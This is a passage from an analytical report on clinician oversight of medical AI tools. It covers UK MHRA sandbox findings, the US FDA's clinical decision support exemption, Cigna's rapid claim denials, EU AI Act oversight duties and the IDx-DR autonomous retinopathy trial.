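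The workshop used the product OncoFlow as its example. OncoFlow prepares information for the meetings where hospital specialists agree on each cancer patient's treatment. One part extracts details such as tumour size from written reports, and another matches them to treatment guidelines. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), OncoFlow's developers tested it on 9,000 tissue reports and 3,000 radiology reports from breast cancer patients.

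They had expected simpler software to be easier to explain and language models to perform better. Rule-based software could pick out dates and numbers but did poorly on the task as a whole, while the final language model extracted up to 90% of the relevant details correctly. In the Airlock workshop, the MHRA called it a myth that an understandable model must be less accurate. The heart attack models support the MHRA's view, since they used data already arranged in columns. OncoFlow is a counterexample, because it has to interpret free text written in many styles.

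OncoFlow provides three kinds of explanation. A written statement describes in plain language how the system works. A "model reasoning" display sets out the steps from the patient's details to the suggested treatment. Charts show which information had the most influence, using LIME and a related method called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose age alone would raise a patient's risk by 10 points, diabetes alone by 4, and the two together by 20. Age contributes 10 points if it is added first and 16 if it is added after diabetes, so SHAP assigns it the average, 13, and assigns the other 7 to diabetes.

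OncoFlow's most useful feature for a doctor is probably that it retrieves and quotes the guideline passages behind each suggestion, which she can check directly. She would still have to check the patient's details against the original reports, because a suggestion could follow correctly from the right guideline but rest on the wrong lymph node result. If the system extracts ten details and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. Workshop participants also pointed out that the system would miss anything that is not in the record, such as the patient's preferences.

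### Asking clinicians and testing them

OncoFlow's developers surveyed 16 clinicians about the explanations they wanted. Seven asked for a full breakdown of the data and the algorithm's logic, six for step-by-step reasoning and three for a brief summary. All 16 wanted the system to communicate its uncertainty. These answers seem very different from those of the clinicians in the earlier workshops, who found a single bar chart too slow to read.

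Cancer specialists preparing for a meeting may have more time than a doctor in a clinic. But asking for detail in a survey takes no effort, whereas the workshop clinicians had real charts in front of them. The survey respondents also expected more detail for high-risk and acute decisions, although acute care leaves the least time to read it. A developer who relied on the survey alone might build displays that few doctors would open.

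Clinicians did raise a specific concern about fairness in another Airlock project. Nineteen trainee general practitioners tried SmartGuideline, a language model that answers medical questions from national guidelines, and 28% thought its answers might be biased. In discussion, they were less worried about the model than about the guidelines, which they felt did not always represent diverse populations. Testing whether the model quoted the guidelines accurately would not have revealed that problem.

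Developers seldom ask clinicians for this kind of advice. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) reviewed 62 studies and found that only 18 (29%) reported involving clinicians in development or evaluation. Seven discussed racial or gender bias in explanations, and three compared the fairness of explanations between groups. Although described as a meta-analysis, the review counts what the studies reported without pooling their results, so it can't show how much explanations help.

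The people the MHRA consulted were not typical clinicians either. It selected the Airlock participants for their expertise, and a doctor who attends a regulator's workshop on AI probably knows more about the subject than most of her colleagues. To encourage frank discussion, the MHRA did not record the workshops, and its reports rely on notes its staff took. Readers can't tell from phrases such as "the group agreed" how many clinicians were present or whether any dissented.

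All eight clinicians in the heart attack pilot said the explanations made them more confident in their diagnoses, especially when the explanations fitted what they already knew. But the explanation for the 97% false positive also fitted medical knowledge, so their confidence doesn't show whether explanations help clinicians tell the AI's correct outputs from its errors.

Testing this would require a larger experiment, in which some clinicians see only the AI's verdict and others also see the explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors clinicians catch, researchers would need about 170 judgements of wrong outputs in each group. The pilot had 16 in total. Regulators could also watch what clinicians do at work. In another Airlock project, a monitoring dashboard at two hospitals showed that clinicians at one were relying too heavily on an AI tool,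 partly because they were tired and short of time.

UK medical device regulations do not mention explainability, and the Airlock's pilot report recommended that the MHRA set out what it expects of manufacturers. The programme's next phase focused on other questions but also examined human review. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concluded that human oversight may not be enough as a "fixed" safety control, because people tend to check a tool less carefully once it has proved reliable. Participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each review and how much they edit. The experiment on drafted replies suggests that edits alone are a poor sign of careful checking.

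## How United States law relies on a clinician's independent review

In the United States, a medical AI tool can be exempt from regulation as a device partly because a clinician can check its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but in 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company can sell exempt software without the FDA's permission and without showing the agency evidence that it works.

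### The four conditions

Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from a device such as a heart monitor.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It is meant to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
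4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The first condition keeps software that reads mammograms or colonoscopy video under FDA regulation, even if a doctor could easily check its output. This is slightly odd, because clinicians can often check an image more easily than advice based on dozens of items in a record.

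The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the latest version of its guidance, explains how the agency applies the conditions and includes dozens of hypothetical tools. The table compares a tool that meets the conditions, which suggests treatments for kidney failure, with one that doesn't, which suggests what to do after an annual mammogram.

| Condition | Kidney tool | Mammogram tool |
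|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Uses the diagnosis, test results and demographics in the record | Uses the record and the radiologist's written findings, not the image |
| Medical information | Met | Met |
| Recommendations to a professional | Lists treatment options | Lists follow-up options |
| Independent review | Identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient matches them and reports missing data | Does not adequately disclose its inputs, the make-up of its test data or the variables behind its advice |

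The mammogram tool fails only the fourth condition. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and clinicians have enough time to consider its suggestions. But they can't tell which facts it took from the record, whether its developer tested it on separate data, or whether the patients in those data resembled their own.

The developer could probably fix all of this with better documentation, without making the tool any more accurate. The FDA recommends that developers of exempt tools describe their validation results, but it sets no minimum for those results. Congress did allow the government to end the exemption for a particular function, after notice and a comment period, if the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

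### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

The FDA published its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, thought it added conditions that Congress had not written. The agency issued a revision on 6 January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and that the agency did not seek public comment first, which was unusual for changes of this size.

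On 29 January the FDA replaced that revision with the current version, which corrects it by removing two leftover references to time-critical decisions. The current version isn't legally binding, but the FDA uses it to tell developers which tools the agency intends to pursue.

The table sets it against the 2022 guidance, which a regulatory consultancy transcribed in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022).

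| Subject | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third and fourth conditions | Fail the fourth condition |
| A single recommendation | Fails the third condition | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| A risk score for a disease | Fails the third condition | The FDA will tolerate some scores, such as long-term heart risk |
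| Transparency | A plain account of inputs, logic or methods, data and validation | A summary of the general approach, with detail suited to the user and no "information overload" |
| Automation bias | More likely with a single answer or an urgent decision | More likely with an urgent decision |

The change on time-critical decisions makes little practical difference, because a tool has to meet all four conditions and a tool for urgent decisions still fails the fourth. The FDA reasons that a clinician who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Its examples of regulated devices include software that analyses a patient's record for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm, so on that reading the sepsis alerts in American hospitals are devices.

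The boundary of "time-critical" is vague. In a 2022 webinar, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), Mark Sendak of Duke asked whether developers could avoid the problem by having a model predict further ahead, so that clinicians had time to read the relevant literature. An official replied that there was no single cut-off because the answer depended on the condition and the setting. The 2026 examples narrow the range a little. A score for heart problems at some future time can escape enforcement, but the same score for the next 24 hours can't. The examples leave it unclear whether a tool that predicts a week ahead can escape enforcement.

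In 2022 the FDA argued that people are more likely to accept a recommendation without considering other information if they receive only one than if they receive a list. The agency dropped that argument in 2026. It now intends not to enforce its medical device requirements for a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. The slides for an FDA webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), list examples, including a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

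This policy is partly circular. To know whether it applies, the developer now has to decide in advance whether only one option suits a patient, which is often what the clinician is supposed to judge. The antibiotic example is particularly puzzling, since more than one antibiotic will often be reasonable. Critics of the 2022 version had a point, because the statute doesn't mention single answers or urgency. But a clinician can't review anything without time, so the FDA's exclusion of urgent tools seems a fair reading of the fourth condition. Its old rule on single answers had less support in the text, although it addressed a real risk. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, for example, radiologists saw a single suggested category and often accepted a wrong one.

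The only research the FDA cites on automation bias in urgent decisions is a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. Many of the medical experiments relevant to the fourth condition are much more recent, and they suggest that clinicians also miss errors when they have plenty of time.

### Whether anyone actually reviews the advice

The fourth condition depends on what the developer intends and what the clinician can do. A tool can meet it even if no clinician reads the basis for its advice, or if those who read it fail to notice mistakes.

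In another FDA example, an exempt tool ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. The developer identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and shows which studies best match the patient. The FDA says the doctor "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess them. If a ranking rests on six studies and the doctor takes ten minutes to read each, she needs an hour for one patient. A similar tool for depression is not exempt, partly because its developer does not provide the full reports. The exemption therefore depends partly on whether doctors can read the reports, but doctors in a busy clinic may not read them even when they are provided.

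In Biro's experiment on drafted replies, physicians could read every word but still missed most of the errors. In the Pakistani trial, trained doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still did much worse when the model's advice contained errors. Neither experiment tested whether a particular product qualified for the exemption, but both suggest that a clinician's opportunity to review advice is a poor substitute for evidence that the tool is safe.

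Complex models make it less clear what independent review means. At the 2022 webinar, an FDA official said that even deep neural networks could qualify for the exemption. A doctor can't follow the calculations in such a network, so she would have to review a description of its inputs, data and validation, plus whatever the software displays about the patient. This information resembles the short briefing that clinicians in the MHRA's workshops wanted. It could help her decide whether a tool suits her patients in general, but it gives her little help in recognising when the tool is wrong about a particular patient.

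The FDA recommends that developers disclose untested subgroups and those in which performance varies widely, which helps with fairness. Its list of recommended disclosures does not explicitly include the label, which is what the model was trained to predict. A good description of the validation would usually reveal it, but only to a doctor who read the description and saw why the label mattered.

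A stricter exemption could require developers to test whether typical users catch planted errors. The FDA already suggests that some developers may need usability tests to check whether their software meets the fourth condition. But a company that decides its product is exempt doesn't have to submit the results, so the agency may never learn whether the company ran a test or what the results were.

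### Clinicians in the evidence for regulated tools

Clinicians have a more formal role in the evidence when a tool is a device. They often supply the reference labels, which are the answers the developer tests the software against. In usability tests, they carry out realistic tasks while observers record where the design causes mistakes. They also take part in reader studies.

In 2018, the FDA allowed Imagen Technologies to market OsteoDetect, a program that marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays. According to the agency's decision summary, Imagen tested the software alone on 1,000 images, with orthopaedic hand surgeons providing the reference answers. The company also had 24 clinicians read the X-rays of 200 patients with and without the software.

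| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without OsteoDetect | 74.7% | 88.9% |
| Clinicians with OsteoDetect | 80.3% | 91.4% |
| OsteoDetect alone, on the 1,000 images | 92.1% | 90.2% |

With the software, the clinicians missed about 20 of every 100 fractures instead of 25, and they raised fewer false alarms. This is better evidence than the exemption requires, because it measures what clinicians do with the output.

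The last row is based on different images, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. It still raises the possibility that clinicians rejected many correct marks and that the software would have found more fractures on its own. A reader study doesn't resolve this, because it usually counts as a success if clinicians do better with the tool than without it.

The averages could also hide fractures that clinicians missed because the software had not marked them, the problem Chen's team found with cancers on mammograms. A developer would have to report clinicians' results separately for the cases the software got wrong to reveal these misses. Performance in small subgroups would also be hard to measure, because a group that made up a tenth of the 200 patients would contribute only 20, and not all of them would have a fracture.

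Even the reference answers have limits. If the surgeons and the software both miss a fracture that is barely visible on an X-ray, the study counts the software's answer as correct. A study of old images also cannot show whether patients recovered better, or whether clinicians would stay careful after a year of seeing mostly correct marks from the software.

In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The seventh is that developers should focus on the performance of the human–AI team rather than the model alone. This is the right thing to measure, but the principle is not binding and doesn't specify what the team should outperform. A comparison with unaided clinicians would be enough for a hospital deciding whether to use a tool, but a hospital deciding whether clinicians need to review every output would also need to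 know how the software performs alone on the same cases.

The FDA sometimes consults advisory committees, panels of outside experts that include clinicians. It doesn't have to follow their advice, and most AI devices reach the market without individual committee discussion. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee takes up broader questions. The committee's second meeting was about AI in mental health, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee*. Experts there wanted regulators to distinguish products people buy for themselves from prescription devices used with clinical oversight. These committees can question what a tool is for and who should supervise it, which readers in a study have no opportunity to do.

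### A competency test for generative AI

The FDA is considering different evidence for devices built on generative AI, such as language models, because nobody can test every question that users might type. It published a discussion paper in August 2026, and Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the proposed assessment, which is modelled on how clinicians train and qualify. The first stage would test the device's knowledge, safety and communication outside the clinic. The second would confirm its performance in real or realistic conditions, for instance by asking clinicians to judge its answers, running it silently alongside normal care, or conducting a randomised trial.

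Clinicians who grade a model's answers can show how often it is wrong, but someone would still have to measure how often the doctors using it notice its errors. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency has also asked whether a tool carries more risk when generalists use it instead of specialists. The risk may well be higher, since a family doctor is more likely to seek advice about a rare disease and less likely to recognise a bad answer.

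The paper is not guidance and does not commit the FDA to anything. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), provider groups have responded by asking the agency to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools they make.

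### The duty to look for discrimination

Anti-discrimination law places a duty on the organisations that use the tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", whether or not they use AI and whether or not the FDA regulates them. The rule covers most hospitals and many medical practices and insurers. It does not directly bind a developer that only sells them software.

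These organisations must not discriminate through their use of decision tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use. These last two duties took effect on 1 May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 regulation's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity, but left the general duties over decision tools in place.

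Giving the duty to organisations makes sense because they see enough patients to detect a bias. But searching for sensitive inputs is a weak test. It would have missed the bias in the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because that algorithm did not use race. The general ban on discrimination would still have applied.

The rule also does not require a clinician to review each output. A hospital could reduce the risk by changing a threshold, replacing the tool or training staff. Changing the threshold or replacing the tool seems more promising for bias that no one can see in a single patient.

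### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

Doctors also review software's output for insurance companies, which may refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna used to check whether the tests and procedures on a claim matched a list of diagnoses for which it would pay. If they did not, a company doctor could sign off on the denial without opening the patient's file. ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

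At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At two minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. The company would have had a strong financial reason to keep the reviews short.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool for matching billing codes, did not use AI, and sped up payments to doctors. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they could not deny anyone care. Cigna is right that the system did not stop patients from having the tests, but patients could still be billed for them, and a doctor can't consider in 1.2 seconds whether a particular patient needed a test. If the decision only required comparing codes, the doctor's signature did nothing but make it look like a medical judgement.

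Under California's SB 1120, passed in 2024 and in effect since January 2025, an insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its tool is too simple to count as AI.

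The requirement to consider the patient's circumstances matters more than the requirement for a licensed professional. Cigna's licensed doctors formally denied the claims, so a law that required only their signature would have allowed the practice to continue. Under SB 1120, a regulator could argue that someone who never opened the file had not considered its contents.

SB 1120 doesn't guarantee a careful review. It sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many cases a doctor may handle in a day, so a reviewer could glance at each file and accept the software's suggestion. A minimum time would be easy to evade, since a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. The law also can't cover most employers that pay for their workers' care directly, because federal law largely exempts their plans from state insurance rules.

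It does let state regulators inspect the software, and they could use the records to look for reviews that last a few seconds or doctors who almost never disagree with the software. Neither pattern would prove that a denial was wrong. A more direct test would be to slip claims that clearly deserve payment into a doctor's queue, with a suggestion to deny them, and count how many she approves.

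## Human oversight under European Union law

Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), most AI that helps with diagnosis or treatment counts as "high-risk". Its maker has to design it so that people can oversee it, and the hospital has to find people who are able to do so. In the United States, by contrast, a clinician's ability to check software's advice can help exempt the software from device regulation.

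### How a medical tool becomes high-risk

Most medical AI tools become high-risk through device law. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a conformity assessment by a "notified body". This is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to check whether products meet the legal requirements. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component.

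A device's class under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 determines whether it needs a notified body. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices, the lowest-risk kind, themselves. But software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, which needs a notified body. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An AI tool that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs is therefore high-risk, however accurate it is.

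The AI Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, Annex III, which includes the triage of emergency patients but not diagnosis.

When a hospital buys an X-ray reader, the company that sells it under its own name is the "provider". The hospital is the "deployer" because it uses the system under its own authority. Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025), in *Who moved my scan?*, think the law should make clearer whether "deployer" means the hospital or the individual clinician. If a doctor is employed by a hospital, the deployer seems to be the hospital, because she works under its authority. A radiologist with her own practice would be a deployer herself.

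A hospital that builds its own tool may also be a provider. Device law partly exempts such tools. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026) reports uncertainty about how that exemption fits with the AI Act.

The EU AI Act places nearly all its duties on providers and deployers. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, applied it to a tool that helps intensive care staff decide which patients can move to another ward. They found that the Act contains little about the clinicians who use such a system, apart from requiring that people can oversee it.

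### Article 14 on a night shift

Suppose a hospital uses software that marks suspected collapsed lungs, pneumonia and tumours on chest X-rays and gives each mark a score from 0 to 100. A junior doctor in the emergency department has to act on the images at three in the morning. No radiologist will look at them until the day shift, so the junior doctor provides the human oversight.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that a person can oversee it effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. The article lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

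She must be able to understand what the tool can and can't do, and to watch for malfunctions. The provider can help by telling her, for example, that the tool misses more collapsed lungs when patients are lying down, as many emergency patients are. But the provider can't know in advance how well the tool will work with this hospital's X-ray machines. Raz and colleagues describe doctors who work this out for themselves, in effect testing where the product is reliable and where it raises too many alarms. A doctor who joined the department last week hasn't had time to do that, so the hospital has to pass on what her colleagues have learned. She is also unlikely to notice a gradual malfunction from one night's images.

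The clinician must be able to remain aware of automation bias. A provider can display a warning, or hide the tool's marks until she has recorded her own reading. The hospital controls her workload and fatigue, which affect how carefully she checks the tool's output.

Whether clinicians interpret the output correctly depends mainly on the tool's design. Many tools' scores are not probabilities, although a score of 70 looks like a 70% chance of disease. If only one in four X-rays with that score shows a collapsed lung, the screen could display that figure. The hospital would still need to check the figure on its own patients, because flagged X-rays are more often false alarms where the disease is rarer.

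The doctor must also be free to ignore the tool or override its output. The provider can make rejecting a mark as quick as accepting it, but the rest depends on the hospital. If its protocol sends every flagged patient for a CT scan unless a consultant agrees otherwise, a junior doctor in practice can't override the tool when the consultant is unavailable. She also needs time. If she has 60 X-rays to check and each takes three minutes, somebody else has to see her patients for three hours of her shift.

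Finally, she must be able to stop the system safely. This is simple if the tool only marks images. If it also moves urgent X-rays to the front of the queue, the provider has to design what happens when she switches it off, perhaps by returning the images to their order of arrival and alerting staff. Somebody then has to read the X-rays unaided, and a hospital that cut its night radiologists after buying the tool may have nobody who can do this well.

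### What the hospital has to provide

Article 26(2) covers much of what design can't by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the X-ray reader, a hospital could comply by training the junior doctor on that tool, giving her written authority to reject its marks and making a radiologist available by phone.

The article sets no minimum experience or reading time, and no limit on the number of images per shift. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but regulators or courts will have to decide that. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, which a hospital could cite to defend having few staff at night.

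Breaching the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*. They also cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

The European Union has already weakened a separate duty to train staff. Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires them only to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and states that nobody has to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge. Article 26(2) still requires overseers to be competent, but it doesn't yet apply.

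The Omnibus does help hospitals check tools for bias. Deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A hospital could then compare the X-ray reader's accuracy between groups, something the doctor on the night shift can't do. But the new article states that it creates no duty to look for bias.

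### The timetable after the Omnibus

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit where device law gives equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage |
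| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices that need a notified body |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Device manufacturers gained 12 months, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. The new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and criticises the Omnibus for mostly delaying them instead of fixing them.

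For many tools the delay will last much longer than a year. The high-risk duties don't apply to systems already on the market on the starting date unless their design later changes significantly, and a model counts as on the market once its first unit has gone on sale. A company that launches an X-ray reader in July 2028 could therefore keep selling the same model to private hospitals for years without meeting Article 14, and those hospitals would have no duty under Article 26(2) to assign competent overseers.

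Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but the amended article doesn't specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority. The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave an old model unchanged instead of improving it. Raz and colleagues report that many developers already switch off a tool's ability to learn once it is in use, to avoid needing new approval from the American regulator.

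### Whether device law could replace the oversight duty

So far, changes to device law have not altered the oversight duty. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, for particular products where device law protects people at least as well. Device law already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, taking into account users' training and working conditions. But it doesn't mention automation bias or a power to override, so it would be hard to argue that it protects patients equally well on this point. The Commission can't limit Article 26 in this way, so the hospital's duty would remain even if Article 14 were limited.

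In December 2025, the Commission proposed a bigger change for medical devices in a separate reform of device law. It would move them to Section B of Annex I of the Act, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Omnibus has already moved machinery there, and the European Union told the Commission to copy the Act's design requirements, including those on oversight, into the machinery rules. The instruction did not cover Article 26. If medical devices were treated the same way, the X-ray reader would still need its override button, but the AI Act would no longer require the hospital to put a competent person in charge of it.

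### Explanations and who assesses them

The Act doesn't require a tool to explain each output. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly, and Article 14 refers to whatever interpretation tools are available. A company could meet these requirements with clear instructions and reliable scores, or it could add a saliency map to each X-ray.

Article 86 gives some patients a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision. Raz and colleagues note that the explanation may not have to cover how the system works. The right also covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so a patient whom an emergency triage system sent to the back of the queue might be able to use it, but a patient whose X-ray the software misread could not.

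Existing explanation methods would be of little help to the doctor on the night shift. A saliency map can't show her whether a mark is correct, and Raz and colleagues cite an experiment on prescribing in which AI advice with an explanation influenced doctors no more than the advice alone. Hummel and colleagues think explanations can contribute to oversight but aren't enough to meet the Act's requirements, because providers also need risk management, standards and legal assessment.

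Specialist clinicians could judge the explanations during the conformity assessment, before any hospital relies on them. This would fit the existing process. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, shows that the AI Act's requirements form part of the assessment a device goes through anyway, and notified bodies already need clinical experts to review a manufacturer's evidence.

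A radiologist on such a review could reject explanations that make no medical sense, but the explanation for a wrong output can make perfect medical sense, as it did for a confident false positive in the MHRA's workshops. The reviewers would learn more by testing whether the explanations help junior emergency doctors tell right outputs from wrong ones.

Under the Medical Device Regulation, the Commission also appoints expert panels of clinicians and scientists. For class III implants and some class IIb devices that deliver or remove medicines, a panel can give an opinion on the notified body's review of the clinical evidence, and the notified body has to justify any decision not to follow it. AI that reads X-rays would not go through this procedure, even in class III. The panels can also help develop guidance and standards, which may be their best opportunity to influence how companies test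 human oversight.

### Awareness without proof

Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it requires only that the overseer can remain aware of the bias. A company could put a warning in the manual and a module in its training course, and reasonably claim to have complied without testing whether doctors then caught more errors. The Pakistani trial suggests that such a course would not be enough.

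A company can't control which clinician is on duty, so it would be unfair for the Act to make it guarantee that clinician's judgement. But the company can test typical users under realistic conditions, which the Act doesn't explicitly require. Article 14 does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could interpret that as demanding results.

Clinical evaluation under device law could supply the missing proof. Manufacturers must provide clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended in normal use. Normal use of the X-ray software includes a tired junior doctor deciding whether to accept its result, so a notified body could ask how doctors perform on the images the software gets wrong.

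Such a study would be feasible. Suppose doctors working alone find 70% of the collapsed lungs that the software misses, and the company wants to show that using the software lowers this rate by no more than 10 percentage points. If the software doesn't actually lower the rate, the usual formula gives about 330 readings of missed cases with the software and 330 without for an 80% chance of showing this. Twenty doctors could each read about 17 missed cases with the software and 17 without. If the software were wrong on one image in ten, each doctor would read about 170 images with it and 170 without. The number needed would differ somewhat because several doctors would read the same images.

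Technical standards could make a test like this routine. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards that spell out the Act's requirements. These standards are voluntary, but authorities presume that a product which follows them complies with the law, so they may settle what "awareness" of automation bias means. Requiring a warning in the manual would change little, but if the standards required results on the software's errors, they would provide proof that Article 14 does not itself require.

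No harmonised standards for AI medical devices exist yet, according to a review that Semedo and colleagues published in September 2026. The 70 studies they reviewed describe gaps in explainability, bias, risk management and clinical evidence, and most official EU guidance on medical devices doesn't mention AI. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and device law together. Semedo and colleagues report that companies are meanwhile using the American FDA's guidance to navigate the European process.

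## Tools that act without a clinician's review of each case

American and European rules are mostly written for tools whose output a clinician sees before it affects a patient. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI that works without this step. It screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Staff at a family doctor's surgery photograph both eyes, and the software returns a result, either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to screen again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

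### Eye screening in a family doctor's surgery

The developers tested the software where they expected clinics to use it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no known retinopathy at 10 American primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded them without knowing the software's result. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm kept the results from the company until the end.

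The table covers the 819 people with a usable result from both sides. "Disease" means retinopathy that is worse than mild, or swelling at the centre of the retina.

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Software cleared the patient | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Sensitivity exceeded the 85% target, but the lower bound of its confidence interval was 81.8%, and the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. About one in 23 of the people the software cleared had the disease. Most of them were not in immediate danger, because the software identified 37 of the 38 people with sight-threatening retinopathy.

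An eye specialist examines everyone the software refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. Nobody examines the people it clears, so for them the tool is fully autonomous. Doing without a clinician is reasonable here, partly because patients would often not be examined otherwise. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. They also cite earlier studies in which eye specialists found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. At the highest of those rates, specialists who saw half of all patients would find about 37 of every 100 cases. Software that detects 87% of the cases it examines would find as many if it reached only 42 of those 100 people.

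Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not refer six of them. It wasn't designed to look for glaucoma, but a specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed the enlargement.

The trial found no significant difference in sensitivity by race or sex, but this is weak reassurance. If the 198 people with the disease had the same racial mix as the rest, only about 56 of them were Black, and a sensitivity measured on 56 people is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Of the 73 people without a usable result, 47% were Black, compared with 28% of the people in the table. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference in racial make-up between these two groups, but a simple comparison of Black participants with everyone else shows a difference that would rarely arise by chance (P ≈ 0.001). The software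 rejected the photographs in fewer than half of the 73 cases, so it may not be the cause, which a clinic could check by recording who gets no result.

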